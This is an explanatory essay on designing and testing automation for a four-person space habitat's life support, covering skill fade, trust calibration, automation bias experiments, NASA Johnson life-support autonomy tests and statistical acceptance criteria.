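Some military equipment has a "battle short" switch, which suspends protective shutdowns so the equipment keeps running in combat. The name comes from the practice of short-circuiting fuses before a battle. A generator that shuts itself down when it overheats may avoid expensive damage, but a warship that loses power during an attack may sink. Refusing a command to keep running is therefore much more dangerous in combat than in port.

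NASA did something similar for the first Moon landing. Gene Kranz, the flight director, recalled that staff blocked Mission Control's main circuit breakers so they could not trip during the descent. He would rather risk a fire in the building than lose power.

A habitat could have a switch like this for its scrubber. If the last working scrubber's motor begins to overheat, an automatic shutdown would save the motor but leave the crew without carbon dioxide removal. The crew would usually have plenty of time to let the motor cool and try again. But if carbon dioxide was already high and the crew needed another hour to reach a rescue vehicle, it would make sense to keep the scrubber running and risk ruining it.

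The switch should have a guard, sound an alert at every station and suspend only specified shutdowns. It should not suspend protection against a fire or an oxygen leak, which could kill the crew sooner than carbon dioxide would. Designers should test how long the equipment can run with those shutdowns suspended and tell the crew the result. The crew should also practice using the switch, because an emergency may leave no time to work out whether breaking a standing rule is safe.

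## Keeping crews skilled and their trust accurate

A crew can take over from automation only if it still knows how to do the work, but reliable equipment gives it few chances to practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the usual way of automating a plant causes this problem. Her examples came mainly from process plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

After designers have automated what they can, people mostly have two jobs left. They watch the automation, and they take over when it fails. Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect trouble:

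1. Manual skill fades without use. A practiced operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, and the process settles smoothly. Someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The swings make a fault harder to find, because the operator cannot tell whether the process is misbehaving or their own control is clumsy.
2. Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they retain little from classroom lessons without practical exercises.
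3. Someone who has not been controlling the process does not know its current state. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who responds to an alarm has had no such preparation.
4. People are poor at watching for rare events. Even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms have to do the watching, and then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can copy down a reading without taking it in.

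When a person has to take over from automation, something has usually gone wrong already, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because it gives operators the least practice.

In the four-person habitat, a crew member could safely study the scrubber's readings for half an hour before touching anything, but a leak leaves no time for that. For failures that need a fast response, Bainbridge recommended drilling people on a realistic simulator until the first steps are automatic, which gives them time to think. If the response takes more actions than a person can do in the time available, the equipment must do some of them.

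Crews also have difficulty supervising a computer's decisions. If designers use a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, the person cannot check its decision by repeating the work and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge proposed that the computer use methods, and work at a pace, that a person can follow, even if another method is more efficient. There is time for this when software diagnoses a scrubber fault, but not when a valve has to respond to a large leak.

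### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. All had learned to fly on basic instruments. Eleven said they at least sometimes practiced with the autopilot off. Only two also practiced without the flight director, a display that tells pilots which control movements to make. None still practiced navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

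The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skills. They stayed on course in 47 of 48 assignments when flying an arrival without the autopilot or flight director. They had more trouble holding their speed when they broke off a landing and climbed away. In one of the two manual conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

The pilots had more serious problems with the mental work, such as tracking the aircraft's position, deciding on the next step and recognizing failed instruments. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 32 cases, and the average miss was nearly 4,700 feet. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With full automation, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared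 with 7 percent without it. How well pilots did the mental tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept the manual skills they had learned well, but got worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

This evidence supports Bainbridge's claim about knowledge more strongly than her claim about manual skill. Students who had used the fullest aid in the AutoCAMS simulation showed the opposite pattern. They became slightly worse at controlling oxygen by hand but no worse at diagnosis. The difference probably comes from what each group had practiced. The students had to check every diagnosis, so they kept practicing diagnosis while the aid controlled the oxygen. The pilots had flown by hand for years, while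 the students had only a few hours of training. People seem to keep a skill if they learned it very thoroughly or continue to use it.

Jamieson and Skraaning found no loss of performance among licensed reactor crews using more automation, and regular training may also help explain why. Wickens and colleagues dispute the finding's relevance.

### A smaller submarine crew

Automation can reduce the number of people available in an emergency as well as their skill. *Submarine Combat Systems Engineering Project Capstone Project* (Becker, Cookinham and colleagues, 2011), a master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School, proposed a more automated combat system for the US Navy's Virginia-class submarines. A combat system detects and tracks other vessels and supports decisions about avoiding or attacking them. The proposal would cut the enlisted combat-system crew, which is only part of the submarine's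 full crew, from 48 to 23.

Seven of the 48 are torpedo specialists, whose number stays the same. The other 41 include sonar, fire control, electronics and radio specialists. A pool of 16 cross-trained operators, working in four shifts of four, would replace those 41. Becker and colleagues simulated the system in heavy traffic using data from the Strait of Gibraltar, where they counted about 130 non-military vessels an hour. The operators were busy 34 percent of the time on average. The estimated saving was about $42 million a year across the Virginia fleet.

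The result depends on several assumptions:

- Software does 75 percent of most sensor and tracking tasks, and does them twice as effectively as a person. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers assumed that the software was half as effective as a person.
- The sensors are good enough, and commanders make the right decisions when they have an accurate picture of the situation.
- Cutting the crew does no harm elsewhere on the submarine. The analysis leaves out damage control, equipment maintenance, meals and cleaning.

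The last assumption matters most for survival. A sailor who watches sonar on one shift may have to fight a fire or repair a pump on another. A crew with 25 fewer sailors has fewer people to hold hoses, carry equipment and relieve tired colleagues. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that the Navy would have to assess maintenance and duties such as damage control before settling on a crew size.

Four operators who are busy 34 percent of the time do the work of about 1.4 fully occupied people. If software had been doing three quarters of the total work and then failed, manual operation might require roughly 5.5 fully occupied people. Shifts currently have six to ten operators, but the proposed arrangement has four. The 12 off-duty operators could help, unless they also had to fight a fire in the same emergency.

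Becker and colleagues wanted the combat system to hand work back gradually as it failed, so that operators could keep up. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because people may not notice a gradual decline in performance. A design can meet both aims by announcing every loss of capability immediately and handing over one task at a time.

In a Cold War essay published by the Naval Submarine League, John Leonard argued for even deeper cuts, saying that good design could reduce crews by a factor of two to four. He reported that sailors on watch spent 20 percent of their time operating equipment and 19 percent maintaining it. He called the other 61 percent secondary, including supervision, monitoring and record-keeping. Some of that work may well be unnecessary, but monitoring helps people know the state of the equipment, and people with time to spare are a reserve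 for emergencies.

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, describe what might happen on a highly automated warship after battle damage. An operator has to take over at short notice, in a situation too complex for the automation, without having followed how it developed. The operator is probably out of practice, and the task may be a secondary duty. Automation frees few people for other work unless it can run alone for long periods, but operators gain little experience when it runs alone most of the time. Frizell and Weir advise designers to avoid relying on standby operators where possible.

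A habitat's crew cannot follow that advice completely, since they cannot run the scrubber by hand all day. But planners can staff and train for an emergency instead of the normal shift. Suppose a leak injures one of the four crew members and another has to care for them. That leaves two people to run the equipment. If at least three of the four can operate the scrubber manually, at least one of the remaining two will know how.

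### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Besides having enough trained people, a crew needs to rely on the automation at the right times. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying on automation without allowing for its limits, and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), described trust as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Trust should also be specific to each task, because software may be excellent at detecting faults and mediocre at explaining them.

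How much checking is sensible depends on the harm an error would do as well as on how often the software is wrong. Checking its advice is worthwhile when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check catches the error × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose replacing the wrong scrubber part wastes three hours, checking the software's diagnosis takes five minutes, and a check catches 57 percent of errors, the rate in the first AutoCAMS experiment. Checking then saves time on average if the software is wrong in more than about one case in 20. If a wrong diagnosis could lead the crew to shut off the oxygen supply, they should check it even when the software is almost always right.

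People may disuse automation for reasons other than distrust. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. They may have wanted to keep their skills, or they may have been bored. She also quoted Sinaiko's observation that people left more of the work to a computer when they had little to do, and overrode it more often when they were busy. A designer who expects automation to help most during busy periods may find that people use it least then.

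### The automated functions of a submarine's camera mast

Some submarines have an optronics mast instead of a periscope, which carries cameras and other sensors above the water. An automated "quick look round" scans the full horizon in a few seconds, and the crew can study the images after lowering the mast. Because the mast is exposed for less time, the submarine is harder to detect.

In *A vision of the future*, Pope, Roberts and colleagues (2019) tested how crews used these functions. They recruited 35 Royal Navy personnel, who worked in teams of three in a realistic simulator. The scenario lasted about 18 minutes and included a fishing vessel and three merchant ships. One set of teams worked as they normally would. The researchers then wrote new operating procedures with expert advice, and other teams followed them in the same scenario.

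| Team | Manual use of the mast | Automated use | Total time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual methods, longest exposure | 899 seconds | 0 | 899 seconds |
| Usual methods, shortest exposure | 174 seconds | 84 seconds | 258 seconds |
| New procedures, longest exposure | 172 seconds | 138 seconds | 310 seconds |
| New procedures, shortest exposure | 33 seconds | 96 seconds | 129 seconds |

Teams using their usual methods mostly treated the mast like a periscope. One team kept it raised for 83 percent of the scenario and never used an automated function. Crews knew the older drills well, and some may have doubted that the automation was reliable. With the new procedures, teams used the automated functions much more and behaved more alike.

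The table shows only the longest and shortest exposures, and Pope and colleagues had not yet done a statistical analysis. The groups also contained different people. But in a later paper on the work, *To utilize automation or not to utilize automation, that is the question*, Roberts, Stanton and colleagues (2021) report that the new procedures greatly reduced disuse and improved productivity and accuracy.

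The change came from telling crews when and how to use the equipment, which is simpler than changing how they feel about it. This does not mean their trust became accurate. A crew that uses automatic scanning because the procedure requires it may also accept a bad scan. Procedures for new automation should therefore explain how to recognize when it is not working and what to do then.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

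Misuse can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine has not raised an alarm. In a commission error, a person follows an incorrect recommendation from the machine. Researchers call the tendency to make these errors automation bias.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied both in a 2008 experiment with AutoCAMS. They warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults had occurred. The other half trained with an aid that made no errors. One student did not follow the instructions, so the results cover 23.

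In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. That fault was overlooked by 80 percent of the students who had only heard a warning, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also checked more data while everything seemed normal, about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups did about equally well, since by then everyone had experienced a missed alarm.

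This training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. At the end of the test, the aid named the wrong fault, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most had not checked all the relevant readings. During the first nine faults, students who later caught the error had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it.

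An earlier experiment by the same research group found the reverse pattern. False diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them more watchful when no alarm was sounding. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. A crew that has practiced only with missed alarms may therefore still accept a wrong diagnosis, so its training needs to include both kinds of failure.

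Manzey and colleagues report that between 21 and 75 percent of people followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid across their earlier experiments. Small samples could explain some of that range. Differences in training could too, because people who had never seen the aid fail checked it less.

### How trust falls and checking lasts

Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 88 students, all using the fullest aid. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

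| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed the error, with no earlier failure | Followed the error, after one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of those who had never seen the aid fail, 20 percent followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 percent of those who had. The difference was statistically significant, but only 11 people made the error. The number of earlier correct diagnoses had no significant effect. This all happened within hours, so the results do not show whether months of good advice would make people careless.

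The groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. One early failure sharply reduced trust, which recovered only slowly as the aid kept giving correct advice. The ratings never quite reached those of the group with no early failure.

The students who had seen an early failure looked at 97 percent of the necessary readings for the rest of the session, even as their trust recovered, compared with 92 percent for the others. A crew can thus feel confident in its software and still check it properly, and a training program should aim for both.

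To find out why people accepted bad advice, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what they had seen. The 11 who made the error had done so in three ways:

- Six had not checked all the readings needed to test the diagnosis.
- Four had opened every necessary reading but could not report it correctly. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was actually much lower.
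- One had seen and remembered the contradictory readings but followed the advice anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

These errors need different remedies. A checklist can help someone who skips readings, but does little for someone who looks at a reading without taking it in. That person would benefit more from predicting the reading before seeing it. For example, the software could display the question "If the valve is blocked, should the flow be high or low?" before showing the actual flow. Someone who notices the contradiction but defers to the software needs clear permission to disagree, and perhaps a second opinion.

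The results only partly conflict with a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as beginners. Many students who were only warned still followed bad advice. Those who had experienced a failure did so much less often, but some still did. Training can make commission errors less common, but designers should not count on it to prevent them all.

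### Displays that show what the automation is doing and why

A good display lets people check automation without reconstructing its work. Bainbridge suggested showing the target range beside each reading. She also warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the display should show when the controller is behaving unusually. The habitat's scrubber panel might read, "Carbon dioxide is normal, but the fan is running 20 percent faster than last week. Possible cause: blocked filter."

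People most need to know the reason for a recommendation when it is risky. Becker and colleagues observed that operators usually accept low-risk suggestions but stop to question risky ones when they should be reacting. Giving a short reason with the recommendation could save some of the time they spend questioning it.

A preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, which Bainbridge summarized, compared industrial control systems and their operators, and it gives some support to clear displays. Operators whose systems gave coherent information reported less stress and better health. They also did better when the process was easy to control, whether manually or automatically. These are correlations, so better-run plants may have had both better displays and healthier staff. The study did not measure whether operators caught more of the automation's mistakes.

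Bainbridge speculated that operators might learn little about a process from a display that interprets everything for them, even though it would help them react quickly. She cited research suggesting that people remember information better when they have to think about its meaning. One compromise is to give the crew the clearest possible display in an emergency but have them work from raw readings in some practice sessions.

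The display may fail along with the software. Bainbridge thought it sensible to wire the most important readings directly to their own instruments and leave the finer detail to software. Crew members should practice with those instruments too, because people who normally use computer displays may struggle when the displays are unavailable. She also advised against making operators switch between screens while making a decision. The scrubber panel should therefore show the carbon dioxide level, airflow and valve positions together.

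### Drills for the four-person habitat

Australian submariners learn to operate a diving and safety console in a 15-day course of lessons and simulator sessions, then continue training at sea, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *CCSM Submarine MSC DSC Operator* (2024). A habitat's crew could also start on a simulator, then move to the real equipment. But a crew bound for Mars may need a skill more than a year after learning it, so practice has to continue during the mission.

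| Skill | How to practice it | How often | What keeps the practice safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the scrubber by hand | One person controls the real scrubber for an hour | Weekly, taking turns | Even with no scrubbing at all, carbon dioxide would rise by only 0.7 mmHg |
| Diagnosing a fault without help | Simulated faults with the software's advice turned off | Every two weeks | The simulator does not control real equipment |
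| Catching missed alarms and wrong advice | Simulated faults that the software overlooks or misdiagnoses | Every three months for each person | The simulator does not control real equipment |
| Responding to a leak | The crew gets up at the alarm, accounts for everyone and closes a hatch | Every three months, sometimes at night | Cabin pressure stays normal |

No experiment has established these intervals, so the crew should adjust them based on how well people perform. The crew should practice diagnosis often because mental skills tend to fade faster than physical ones. The weekly scrubber session gives each person about 13 hours of manual control a year. Each session should begin only when carbon dioxide is at or below its usual 2 mmHg, which keeps the cabin under the 3 mmHg limit even if the person makes a serious mistake.

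The crew should also rehearse faults that are not in the manual. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that no one has imagined, but Bainbridge suggested using unlikely events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. These exercises teach people how to investigate a problem. Ground staff could choose each drill's faults and send them to the simulator without telling the crew.

### Deliberate faults

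The crew may never see the diagnostic software make a mistake in normal use. Suppose the air system has two faults a month on a 30-month mission, and the software misdiagnoses one fault in 100. The chance that all 60 diagnoses are correct is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. The first error, if there is one, may come after two years of correct diagnoses. Training is the only reliable way for the crew to experience a misdiagnosis before a real one occurs.

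Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That is a good reason to keep deliberate faults out of the software that runs the air system. Introducing them in a simulator instead avoids most of the problem, especially if the crew knows that the simulator's errors are part of the training. But they should not know during a drill which diagnoses are wrong.

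Drills can distort how reliable the crew thinks the software is. If one diagnosis in five is wrong during drills, the crew may start to expect real advice to be wrong that often. The debriefing should include the software's actual record, with separate figures for alarms and diagnoses. It is also best not to schedule a deliberate failure just before a difficult repair, since trust drops quickly after an error and recovers slowly.

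### Signs that trust has drifted

The software can record how people use its advice, both in drills and during real faults. Some changes deserve attention:

| Trust may be too high | Trust may be too low |
|---|---|
| People approve diagnoses faster, although the faults have not become simpler | People often switch to manual outside practice sessions |
| They open fewer of the necessary readings | They repeat work the software has already done correctly |
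| They cannot say afterwards what the readings showed | They reject correct advice in drills |
| They accept wrong advice in drills | They silence alarms without investigating |

None of these signs is conclusive. Someone may approve a diagnosis quickly because they have become better at checking it, or switch to manual because the automation is performing badly. Trust ratings can help interpret these signs but should not replace them, because the students' trust recovered while their checking stayed the same. A count of opened readings can also mislead, because five of the 11 students who followed bad advice had opened every reading they needed.

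Drills with wrong advice provide the most direct evidence, but a small crew produces little of it. Four people who each face one wrong diagnosis every three months complete 16 tests a year. If each person had a 20 percent chance of accepting the wrong advice in each test, the crew would have only about a 3 percent chance of a year with no errors. If that chance were 5 percent per test, the crew would have a 44 percent chance of an error-free year. An error-free year would therefore be good evidence against a serious problem, but it would not show that the crew always catches mistakes.

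Commanders should use these records to choose the next exercise, not to rank or punish people. Crew members who expect to be scored on whether they open readings can easily open them all without looking at them.

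## Testing the arrangement before lives depend on it

Drills can show how well a crew works with its software, but engineers also have to test the whole arrangement before a mission depends on it. No single test is enough, so they run several, starting with those that put nobody at risk.

| Test | How it would work for the habitat | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of human errors | Go through each step of a scrubber repair and ask what happens if someone skips it or works on the wrong unit | Errors nobody thinks of |
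| Simulation with injected faults | The real control software runs a simulated air system while engineers make parts fail | Faults nobody included in the simulation |
| Trials with representative operators | People like the crew handle simulated faults on the real panels | The effects of months of routine |
| Parallel running without authority | The software reads live data and records what it would do, while people control the equipment | What would have happened if the software had acted |
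| Authority in stages | The software controls one function while someone watches, then more functions for longer periods | Rare failures |

The error analysis comes first because it takes few resources and suggests faults for the later tests. If it shows that someone could leave a valve closed after a repair, engineers can close that valve in the simulation and see whether the software or the crew detects the problem.

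Malin and Schreckenghost (2001), in *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed*, describe a simulated air system at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In their demonstration, a blower or a heat exchanger switched off unexpectedly. If the air did not cool after the software had turned on the heat exchanger, the software diagnosed the exchanger as off. The control software restarted the blower itself but prompted a person to restart the heat exchanger, so the demonstration tested the division of work as well as the diagnosis.

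Early trials can use people who are easier to recruit than the eventual crew, if someone later checks the results. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes how NRC researchers began with novices, then repeated the work with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale control room simulator. A former operator on the research team played the crew's supervisor so that all participants faced similar conditions. In later experiments in the series, more automation did not consistently reduce workload, so a habitat's trials should measure workload as well as errors.

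*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, describes an example of parallel running from two Space Shuttle flights in 1996 and 1997. Software on the ground read live data and followed the astronauts' steps as they checked and moved the Shuttle's robot arm. The crew did not know about the software, and it could not command the arm. It kept up even when data dropped out or the crew skipped a procedure. But running software without authority does not test how it handles the results of its own mistakes, so at some point engineers have to let it act.

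### The NASA Johnson life-support tests

Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center gave software more authority over life support in a series of tests that began in 1995. That year one man lived for 15 days in an airlock connected to a chamber of wheat, which absorbed his carbon dioxide and supplied his oxygen. The software monitored the wheat's climate and nutrients and gave warnings, as Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues describe in *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (2005).

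In 1997 four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days. Conventional equipment recycled the air for three of them, and wheat in a separate chamber produced enough oxygen for the fourth. This time the software controlled equipment, moving oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew's chamber, the wheat, an airlock and storage tanks. It also scheduled planting, harvesting and the burning of solid waste.

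The software had three tiers. A planner set tasks, such as storing enough oxygen to burn the next batch of waste. A sequencer turned each task into steps, such as emptying a tank and monitoring its pressure as it filled. Low-level programs, the regulatory layer, operated the pumps and valves. A person could do the work of any tier, so the engineers could install the lowest tier first and add the others later. They also validated the sequencer on a simulation of the chambers and incinerator, which Malin, Fleming and Hatfield (1998) describe in *Interactive Simulation-Based Testing of Product Gas Transfer Integrated Monitoring and Control Software*.

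The software ran around the clock for 73 days. In previous tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the control console, or 112 hours a week. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues report in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* that the new system typically needed six to eight hours of attention a week, plus six hours each time waste was burned and three for each planting and harvest. With waste burned every four days, that comes to about 18 to 20 hours a week. The earlier figure may cover more equipment, so the saving could be smaller than it appears. The crew also spent roughly 1.5 hours a day on maintenance and repair, and ground staff were on duty at all times.

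The team then tested water recycling without a crew. The lower two tiers ran a biological water processor during a 450-day test. From 2001 to 2002, the software controlled the complete water system for which Martin and colleagues later designed their permissions. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues report in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that it ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or almost 99 percent.

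"Unattended" is too strong a word. For the first three months, the water engineers required someone to be there overnight. A software engineer was also on call each week and checked the system three or four times a day, including weekends. The percentage probably measures the share of time that the software was operating, which is how Schreckenghost and colleagues describe it.

The percentage also doesn't show how the 84 hours of downtime were distributed. If the four-person habitat's scrubber stopped for one hour 84 separate times, each stop would add about 0.7 mmHg of carbon dioxide, and the level could stay within the normal limit throughout. A single 84-hour stop would raise it to about 60 mmHg, four times the Apollo 13 peak. An acceptance test for life support should therefore limit the longest interruption as well as the total downtime.

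### When people stepped in

Much of the human work in these tests was routine. Engineers calibrated sensors, changed filters and copied data logs between computers three times a week. They also suspended the automation to try different settings, because nobody had run biological recycling for so long before.

People also intervened after surprises, such as microbes clogging the water processor. Some of the wheat died when nutrients leached away, so staff planted more and adjusted the nutrients themselves. Computers and networks also failed. Schreckenghost and colleagues found that living systems were more likely to behave unexpectedly than chemical and mechanical ones.

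People also intervened for safety. The software had to stop adding carbon dioxide to the wheat chamber when anyone was inside. Schreckenghost's *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* describes interlocks that could suspend all automatic control.

The engineers learned several things about letting people work on a partly automated system:

- **Suspend only what conflicts with the job.** Staff could block a single procedure or stop automatic commands to a whole subsystem.
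- **Keep monitoring in manual.** The software continued to give warnings while a person had control, and it kept track of the changes they made.
- **Put a time limit on suspensions.** When staff suspended an automatic shutdown to clear out microbes by hand, it came back on by itself after 20 minutes.
- **Check the equipment before resuming.** Someone might have forgotten to turn a valve, so the software checked the state of the hardware before each command.
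- **Help people catch up.** Once the engineers trusted the system, they rarely looked at it. When something went wrong, they took a long time to work out what had happened, so the team added alarms, overview displays and easier access to past data.

### A network fault that stopped several subsystems

About every six weeks, faulty data from the space center's wider network stopped the sequencer from communicating with the low-level programs. Its messages then piled up on a shared communications server, which crashed after about an hour and stopped every low-level program connected to it. According to Freed and colleagues, this always happened between the last check at night and the arrival of laboratory staff six hours later.

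The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. Once, a pump drained a tank and pushed air into the filter beds, and staff had to repack one of the beds. Another time, high-pressure air ruined a set of membranes.

This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables a system and its backup together. The low-level programs should have been able to protect the equipment when the sequencer failed, but they and the sequencer depended on the same server. The engineers added watchdog timers to the low-level programs. If a program received nothing from the sequencer for a set time, such as five minutes, it put its subsystem into a protected state. It could do this well before the server crashed.

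In the protected state, most of the water equipment had its pumps and heaters switched off. A habitat's scrubber should instead keep running on a fixed cycle.

### Why mission managers would not fly the software

Despite these results, Freed and colleagues reported that mission managers usually considered such software an unacceptable risk. They gave several reasons:

- Its decisions were hard to understand and inspect. Traditional spacecraft software follows a timed list, such as turning a thruster on at one moment and off two seconds later. The newer software receives a goal, such as keeping a camera pointed at a target, and chooses its own actions.
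- It could meet far more situations than anyone could test. Some errors appeared only when two parts of the program acted in a particular order.
- It was usually either research software, which rarely met flight standards, or new software written for one mission. In the second case, the mission would be its first real use.
- Engineers can flight-test an airliner extensively. Its pilots can usually take over or land if they find a problem, but a spacecraft offers fewer such chances.

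Experience with a NASA program called Remote Agent supported some of this caution. Engineers intended it to control the Deep Space 1 probe for the whole mission, but managers cut this to partial control during a two-week period when nothing critical was happening. Part of the program still froze in flight because two of its processes were each waiting for the other.

Freed and colleagues proposed three kinds of evidence that could earn trust. One was automated checking of the software, including model checking, which works through the possible orders of events in a model of the program. Before Remote Agent flew, model checking had found several timing errors that ordinary tests had missed. The error that froze the program was of the same type but in a part the model checking had not covered.

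They also proposed giving the software more freedom in small steps. Managers might first let it adjust the timing of planned actions, then their order, then the method, and only later let it choose which goals to pursue. In the habitat, the software could begin by reporting faults, then start the standby scrubber with approval, then start it unless someone objected. At first, it would do this only while someone was awake to watch. After a dangerous error, it should go back a step until engineers had found and fixed the cause.

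The team also proposed long use, preferably by many people in different settings. They thought the water engineers would never have recognized most of the changes they needed in a shorter test. But each change also means that part of the record comes from an earlier version of the software.

NASA did not adopt this approach for the space station's life support. *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) explains that operators on the ground still ran it mainly by following standard procedures. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) found that it still used conventional low-level controllers. NASA had required automatic fault detection and recovery for the station's water system but dropped the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult.

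Jones attributes the lack of progress largely to the small number of systems in use. Carmakers have refined automation over many models and about a billion cars, but only one life-support system of this type was operating in space. He also argues, as he did in 2003, that reliability deserves more attention than advanced control. The failures at Johnson partly support this, since many came from sensors, pumps and networks. But a crew near Mars cannot rely on controllers in Houston. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) listed better ways to verify autonomous systems among the technologies NASA most needed.

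### How much a clean record proves

Suppose software has a probability p of failing in each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the software fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. At two real faults a month, 3,000 trials would take 125 years, but a simulator running one-hour trials around the clock could complete them in 125 days.

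The trials also have to be independent and realistic. Repeating a trial with the same blocked valve 3,000 times shows little about how the crew and automation would handle a leaking one. Engineers should vary the fault, its timing, the state of the cabin and what the crew is doing.

The same rule applies to continuous running, with time in place of trials. The water test lasted 282 days. Even if nothing had gone wrong, it would have shown only that serious failures happened less than once every 94 days on average. One unit would have to run for about 70 years without a serious failure to show that a 30-month mission had less than a 10 percent chance of one. Ten identical units could together complete that running time in seven years, which is why Jones's comparison with cars matters.

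The three months of staffed nights were even weaker evidence. Even if all 90 nights had been trouble-free, the failure rate could have been as high as one night in 30. The engineers had enough time to become comfortable with the system, but three months was too short to show that it was safe for a crew.

### Backups that fail together

Because such long tests are often impractical, designers may try to combine two less reliable layers. If each fails once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If some failures are shared, the calculation becomes

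chance that both fail = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

where p is each layer's failure rate and s is the share of its failures that also disable the other layer.

| Share of failures in common | Both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 900 |
| 50 percent | About 1 in 200 |

If the two layers share a tenth of their failures, those shared failures account for nearly all of the remaining risk. Separating the layers' power, wiring and sensors would then help more than adding a third layer that depends on the same ones. Testing each layer alone cannot reveal shared failures, so engineers have to run both together and then cut off whatever the layers share.

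A person who checks software can also make the same mistakes it does. In the AutoCAMS experiment, people without a diagnostic aid misdiagnosed about 9 percent of faults. If the software is wrong once in 100 times and people err independently of it, both will be wrong about once in 1,100 times. But when the aid's diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 people using it were wrong too. At that rate, both would be wrong about once in 230 times.

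### Testing handovers on surprised, tired and busy people

A crew member who knows that a test starts at 10 a.m. will be awake, near the panel and expecting an alarm. In a real failure, the same person may be asleep or in the middle of a repair. For the 1-square-centimeter leak, someone who wakes slowly could have two minutes left to close the hatch instead of nine, and a scheduled daytime test would not reveal this.

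Test staff should therefore tell the crew the month of a drill but not the day or hour. Some drills should come in the middle of the night or when the crew is short of sleep, as the McCain's crew was. Others should interrupt demanding work. In a few, the software should stop without sounding an alarm, as it did in the water laboratory. Staff who are awake and not taking part should watch the real equipment and be able to stop the drill.

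The slowest responses matter more than the average. To be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of handovers will finish in time, testers need 29 successful drills in a row, which takes about seven months at one drill a week. Several crews should take part, because one crew will get better with practice and its drills will not be independent.

People who pass 29 surprise drills in a row could still have a failure rate of one in ten. Running enough drills to show that people fail less than once in 1,000 times would be impractical, so people should not be the only protection against a failure that can kill within minutes.

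### Acceptance criteria for the four-person habitat

The pass marks below follow from this habitat's time budgets, and a different design would need its own.

| Function | Test on the ground | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Start the standby scrubber | 3,000 varied faults in simulation and 300 on real equipment | It starts every time |
| Keep removing carbon dioxide | A 90-day run with a crew, during which engineers make parts fail | No interruption longer than an hour, and carbon dioxide stays below 3 mmHg |
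| Hold pressure during a leak | Release air from an empty cabin as fast as a 1-square-centimeter hole would | Pressure stays within 2 kPa of normal for ten minutes; the gas valve stays shut if only one sensor indicates a leak |
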